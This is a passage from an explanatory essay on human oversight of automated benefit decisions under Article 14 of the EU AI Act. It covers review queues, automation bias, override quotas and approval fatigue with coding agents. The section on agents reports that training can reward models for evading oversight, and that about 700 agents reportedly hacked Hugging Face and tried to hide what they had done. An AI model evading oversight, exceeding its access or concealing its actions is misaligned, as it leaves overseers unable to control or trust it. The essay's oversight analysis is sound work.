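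Errors the system makes with confidence are also hard to learn from. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) explains that in such systems the right answer becomes known only when somebody reviews the case. The agency would learn a lot about the doubtful claims its officers review, but nothing about the other 7,000. It could fix this by having officers read a random 200 of those 7,000, which would turn up four errors on average.

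The agency could also let the software pay claims but not refuse them, as Canada's immigration department does with visas. Every potential refusal would then go to an officer, but officers may not have time to review them all. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) therefore evaluates review queues by the wrong answers left unreviewed when the reviewers' time runs out.

### What the officer sees first

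In the original system, the benefits officer sees a score and a recommendation before any medical evidence. The agency could reverse the order. The officer would read the surgeon's letter and the employment history, record a provisional decision, and only then see the score. If the two conflicted, the officer would look again and give a reason for the final choice.

The evidence for this is indirect. Hiding the AI's results from radiologists worked well in the ScreenTrustCAD breast-screening study, but joint discussions of suspicious scans may explain some of the gain. Officers who have committed to an answer may also defend it against good advice. That would have done more harm than good in the knee-scan experiment, where the AI's correct diagnoses corrected far more readings than its wrong ones spoiled. An officer in a hurry could also enter "refuse" on every file, expecting the software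 to agree. The agency could at least use the provisional decisions to see how often the score changed officers' minds, and in which direction.

Software can also present several possible answers. Conformal prediction uses past cases to build a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, say 95% of the time. The set might contain only "grant" for a clear claim, but both "grant" and "ask for more evidence" for a doubtful one. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) reports earlier work by Straitouri and colleagues in which such sets improved the joint performance of experts and software.

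The 95% is an average, so results can be poor for a rare kind of case unless the designers calculate the sets separately for each kind. The method probably helps most with questions that have many possible answers, such as a diagnosis. It would not have helped the warehouse worker, because her file held the wrong employment record, so the set might well have contained only "refuse".

Explanations can mislead too. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients with the help of a model. When the model's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple explanation, the clinicians chose much less accurately. An explanation can show how a system usually works without showing that this is a case the system can't handle reliably. For high-stakes decisions, the EDPS prefers models that people can understand without a separate explanation, such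 as decision trees, according to a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

Even a transparent decision tree would have refused the worker for being in full-time work, so the officer needed to know where that information came from. If the screen had shown the date of birth on the payroll record next to the claimant's, the officer could have spotted the mix-up in seconds. Privacy rules can prevent this comparison. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends masking sensitive data that reviewers do not strictly need. An agency that decided reviewers did not need dates of birth would have hidden the detail that could reveal the error.

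### Overriding and stopping

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to override and stop a system. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns this requirement into checks for assessors, such as confirming that a human operator can take control at any time. A system with working controls would pass that check even if its operators were too afraid to use them.

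Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above, and advisers had too much work and no clear guidance on when to disagree. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains more generally that the AI Act requires a person who can override the system, while the systems penalise that person.

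Paperwork can discourage officers from rejecting the software's recommendations. If accepting a recommendation takes one click but rejecting it takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature, a tired officer will accept. The agency could require one sentence of reasons for either decision and leave an officer's rate of agreement with the software out of performance reviews. The EDPS checklist also recommends stating the power to override in the job description and giving operators "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal.

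Halting the whole system creates a backlog, though. Suppose 1,000 claims arrive each day and officers can decide 400 by hand. Every day without the software adds 600 claims to the queue, so a supervisor who suspects a fault but can't prove it will be reluctant to halt the system. Suspending only refusals, or only those that rely on payroll records, is easier because payments can continue.

The designers also have to decide in advance what counts as a safe state. In a benefits system, a safe state might mean that existing payments continue, the agency sends no refusals, and unfinished claims return to the last stage that a person checked. The agency would need a list of past decisions that relied on the faulty component, because stopping the software doesn't help people whose claims have already been refused.

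### Sixty-three seconds

An officer who handles 400 cases in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each. If a proper override takes ten minutes, because the officer has to ring an employer and write down what they said, ten overrides take 100 minutes and leave 49 seconds for each of the other 390 cases. Twenty overrides leave 35 seconds for each of the other 380.

The more errors an officer corrects, the less likely that officer is to notice the next one. When officers have a quota, one who overrides the software twenty times a day looks slow next to a colleague who never overrides it and meets the quota easily. A manager can therefore defeat the right to override by setting a quota, without telling anyone not to use it.

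According to the EDPS, Robodebt's targets rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them.

The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift. It also suggests that people should have no other tasks while they oversee a system, and should get a break from high-stakes or distressing decisions. But the checklist is a voluntary self-assessment tool for EU institutions.

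If reading a file carefully takes 12 minutes, an officer can read at most 35 a day, so 400 files a day need eleven or twelve officers instead of one. Deferral can reduce that number, but it also makes the remaining work harder. Suppose that 70% of claims are easy and take five minutes, while the rest take 20. The average is nine and a half minutes. Once the software settles the easy claims, every remaining file takes 20 minutes, and an agency that still allows nine and a half gives officers less than half the time they need. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem in 1983, when she wrote that automation leaves people with the tasks that designers couldn't automate.

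### Finding out whether reviewers still notice

One way to test officers is to put invented claims with known errors into their queues. The EDPS checklist recommends doing this regularly, as long as it doesn't harm the officers' performance or anyone affected by the decisions. Planted errors may also keep officers alert, because they see errors more often.

In the short term, the results are a weak measure of any one officer's performance. With two invented claims a day, an officer sees about 40 in a month. If the officer catches 20, the true catch rate could be between about 35% and 65%. An office of 50 officers would have 2,000 results in the same month, enough to show whether its review works at all. Officers may also learn to recognise invented claims, so the agency should base these claims on mistakes it has made.

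The agency could also have a second officer decide some files without seeing the first officer's decision. The checklist recommends independent review by more than one person for all decisions with legal effects, along with a record of how often reviewers disagree and a procedure for settling disagreements. Having a second officer read every refusal would double the work. Reading a random 5% would take much less work and still measure consistency, but it would directly protect few claimants. Two officers may also agree because they have both read the same false record.

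The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but by itself it doesn't show whether officers override the right recommendations. If two officers each handle 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong, and each overrides 200, both have an override rate of 2%, even if one caught every error and the other caught none.

| | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
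| Officer who overrides the 200 wrong ones | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Officer who picks 200 at random | 200 | 4 | 196 | 392 |

Both have an override rate of 2%, but the second has almost doubled the number of errors. A rate near zero can mean that the software is excellent or that officers aren't reading the files, and a rate of 30% can mean that the software is bad or that officers are rejecting good advice. An agency therefore needs the error detection rate as well as the override frequency, and the checklist lists both. It should avoid setting a target for overrides, since officers told to override 5% of recommendations will do so whether or not those recommendations are wrong.

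If a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly, the checklist treats that as a defect that its makers should deal with before the system goes into use.

### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal through many steps, such as searching files, changing records and sending messages. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that requiring a person to approve every step before the agent takes it "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose".

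The best evidence comes from programming. Anthropic's Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software, and in manual mode it asks users for permission as it works. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

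Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Having less to lose may explain their low catch rate, but it less easily explains why the rate fell during a session. The testers blocked only six commands that the automated check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

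Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue". Many users avoid approval requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

Users reject far more of the plans (39%) that the agent presents before it starts work. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with. Either way, an objection to the plan can redirect the whole task. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues for oversight before the agent acts and maps it to the abilities that Article 14 requires.

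An agency could also require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Suppose an AI agent takes 60 steps to process a benefits claim, and two of them are irreversible, such as sending the decision letter. An officer who handles 20 claims a day would receive 40 requests instead of 1,200, which might be few enough to read. Claude Code's automated check is similarly designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

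But serious harm can come from steps that are each easy to undo. The benefits agent might attach the namesake's payroll record, update the employment history, recalculate the score and draft a refusal. An officer could reverse any of these steps, so none would need approval. The agent would first request approval for the letter, and by then the whole file would support the refusal. The officer would be in the same position as before the agency had an agent. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion platform, warns of harm from such "individually innocuous actions".

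*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* therefore proposes rules that apply to the whole sequence of actions an agent takes. For example, if an agent had changed a claimant's employment history, a rule could forbid it to send a refusal until a person had confirmed the change. Such rules only cover dangerous combinations of actions that somebody has thought of in advance.

### Article 14 and the agent

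*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that the AI Act does not generally require approval before an agent acts. The provider must assess the risk that remains after its other safeguards. If an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the system needs confirmation requests, limits that the deployer can adjust and, where possible, a way to undo actions. Reviewing such an action afterwards is not enough. Sending an email or making a payment may therefore need approval in one system but not in another.

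The paper suggests suspending only the steps that depend on the one awaiting approval, so that other work can continue. While an officer checked the payroll record, for example, the agent could still request a missing medical report but could not calculate the score. Once the officer finished, the system would reassess the waiting steps before carrying them out.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) is more doubtful that Article 14 can work for agents. An automatic shutdown needs a trigger specified in advance, and triggers are hard to specify for an agent that works in unfamiliar situations. Restoring an earlier state is impossible if the agent has done something irreversible. The paper also argues that the Act requires providers to specify oversight measures but does not clearly require deployers to carry them out. This is debatable, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions. Still,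 a provider who wants the measures used would be wise to build them into the product.

An agent also might not cooperate. *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that training can reward a model for evading oversight, and that the model may then do so even if its instructions clearly forbid it. The paper concludes that the controls have to be outside the model.

On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops itself. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that, under the code's Human Control Requirements, a model must respect attempts to interrupt it, correct it or shut it down. It must not give itself more access, hide records of its actions from human auditors, or keep working after its authorisation expires. Customers can adjust many aspects of a model's behaviour, but not these requirements.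 If a model can't complete a task without breaking a rule, it should fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*.

Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft, so nobody knows how well models will follow it. The company expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the matter was urgent after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July and at times tried to hide what they had done (interview in The Indian Express, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*).

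In an essay on October 10, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, advised companies to assume that a model is compromised rather than rely on its good behaviour. He wants them to keep an "emergency brake" so that an authorised person can always "pause or shut down a model mid-task", as The Straits Times' *Microsoft CEO Nadella calls for ‘emergency brake’ on advanced AI* reports. His seven principles, listed in NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026), also include permissions that the model cannot change and tamper-resistant records that people can read. A company can use both approaches, and would be unwise to do without the external controls while the code remains untested.

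Even a working stop button can cause harm if it interrupts a task partway through. Suppose a software agent is moving a claimant from one benefit to another, and someone stops it after it has closed the old claim but before it has opened the new one. The claimant then has no income. Designers could prevent this by having the agent open the new claim first, or by making the system complete or cancel both steps together.

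### The benefit claim, redesigned

The warehouse worker's agency could combine these measures as follows. The paragraph numbers refer to Article 14 of the AI Act.

| Change | Duty it serves |
|---|---|
| A clerk resolves any conflict between the claim and other records before the software calculates a score | Accurate data (GDPR); detecting anomalies (14(4)(a)) |
| The software may pay clear claims, but every proposed refusal and every doubtful claim goes to an officer | Meaningful involvement in refusals (GDPR, Article 22) |
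| The officer records a provisional decision before seeing the score | Awareness of automation bias (14(4)(b)) |
| The screen shows the software's confidence and the source of each important fact | Correct interpretation (14(4)(c)) |
| Accepting and overriding take the same effort, and neither affects an officer's appraisal | Power to override (14(4)(d)); authority (AI Act, Article 26) |
| A supervisor can suspend refusals, or a single data source, while payments continue | Stopping in a safe state (14(4)(e)) |
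| No officer handles more than 35 files a day | Necessary support (AI Act, Article 26); time for meaningful involvement |
| The agency plants test claims, has some files read twice and samples the automatic payments | Monitoring (AI Act, Article 26) |
| A refusal letter names the decisive facts and someone who can correct them | Explanation (AI Act, Article 86); the chance to contest a decision (GDPR) |

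The automatic payments may need a legal basis of their own, because granting a benefit also has legal effects. In Canada, an officer would have to approve them if the system were rated impact Level III or IV.

If 400 claims arrive each day and 140 are either doubtful or proposed for refusal, officers need 28 hours to read those 140 at 12 minutes each. That requires four officers working seven-hour days, while the old system used one officer, who had 63 seconds per file. The agency would also have to pay for the clerk's checks, the second readings and the test claims.

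When the worker files her claim, the software finds a payroll record from three months after her injury. The record conflicts with her statement that she has not worked since. The clerk sees that the date of birth does not match hers and deletes the record. Her score is therefore 41 instead of 78, and the software pays the claim without an officer reading it.

If the clerk misses the difference, the software recommends a refusal and an officer gets the file. The officer reads the surgeon's letter, provisionally decides to grant the claim, and then sees a score of 78 based on a payroll record. The officer has time to ring the employer. If the officer refuses the claim anyway, the refusal letter names the employer the worker supposedly worked for, and she can ring the agency that day to say she has never worked there.
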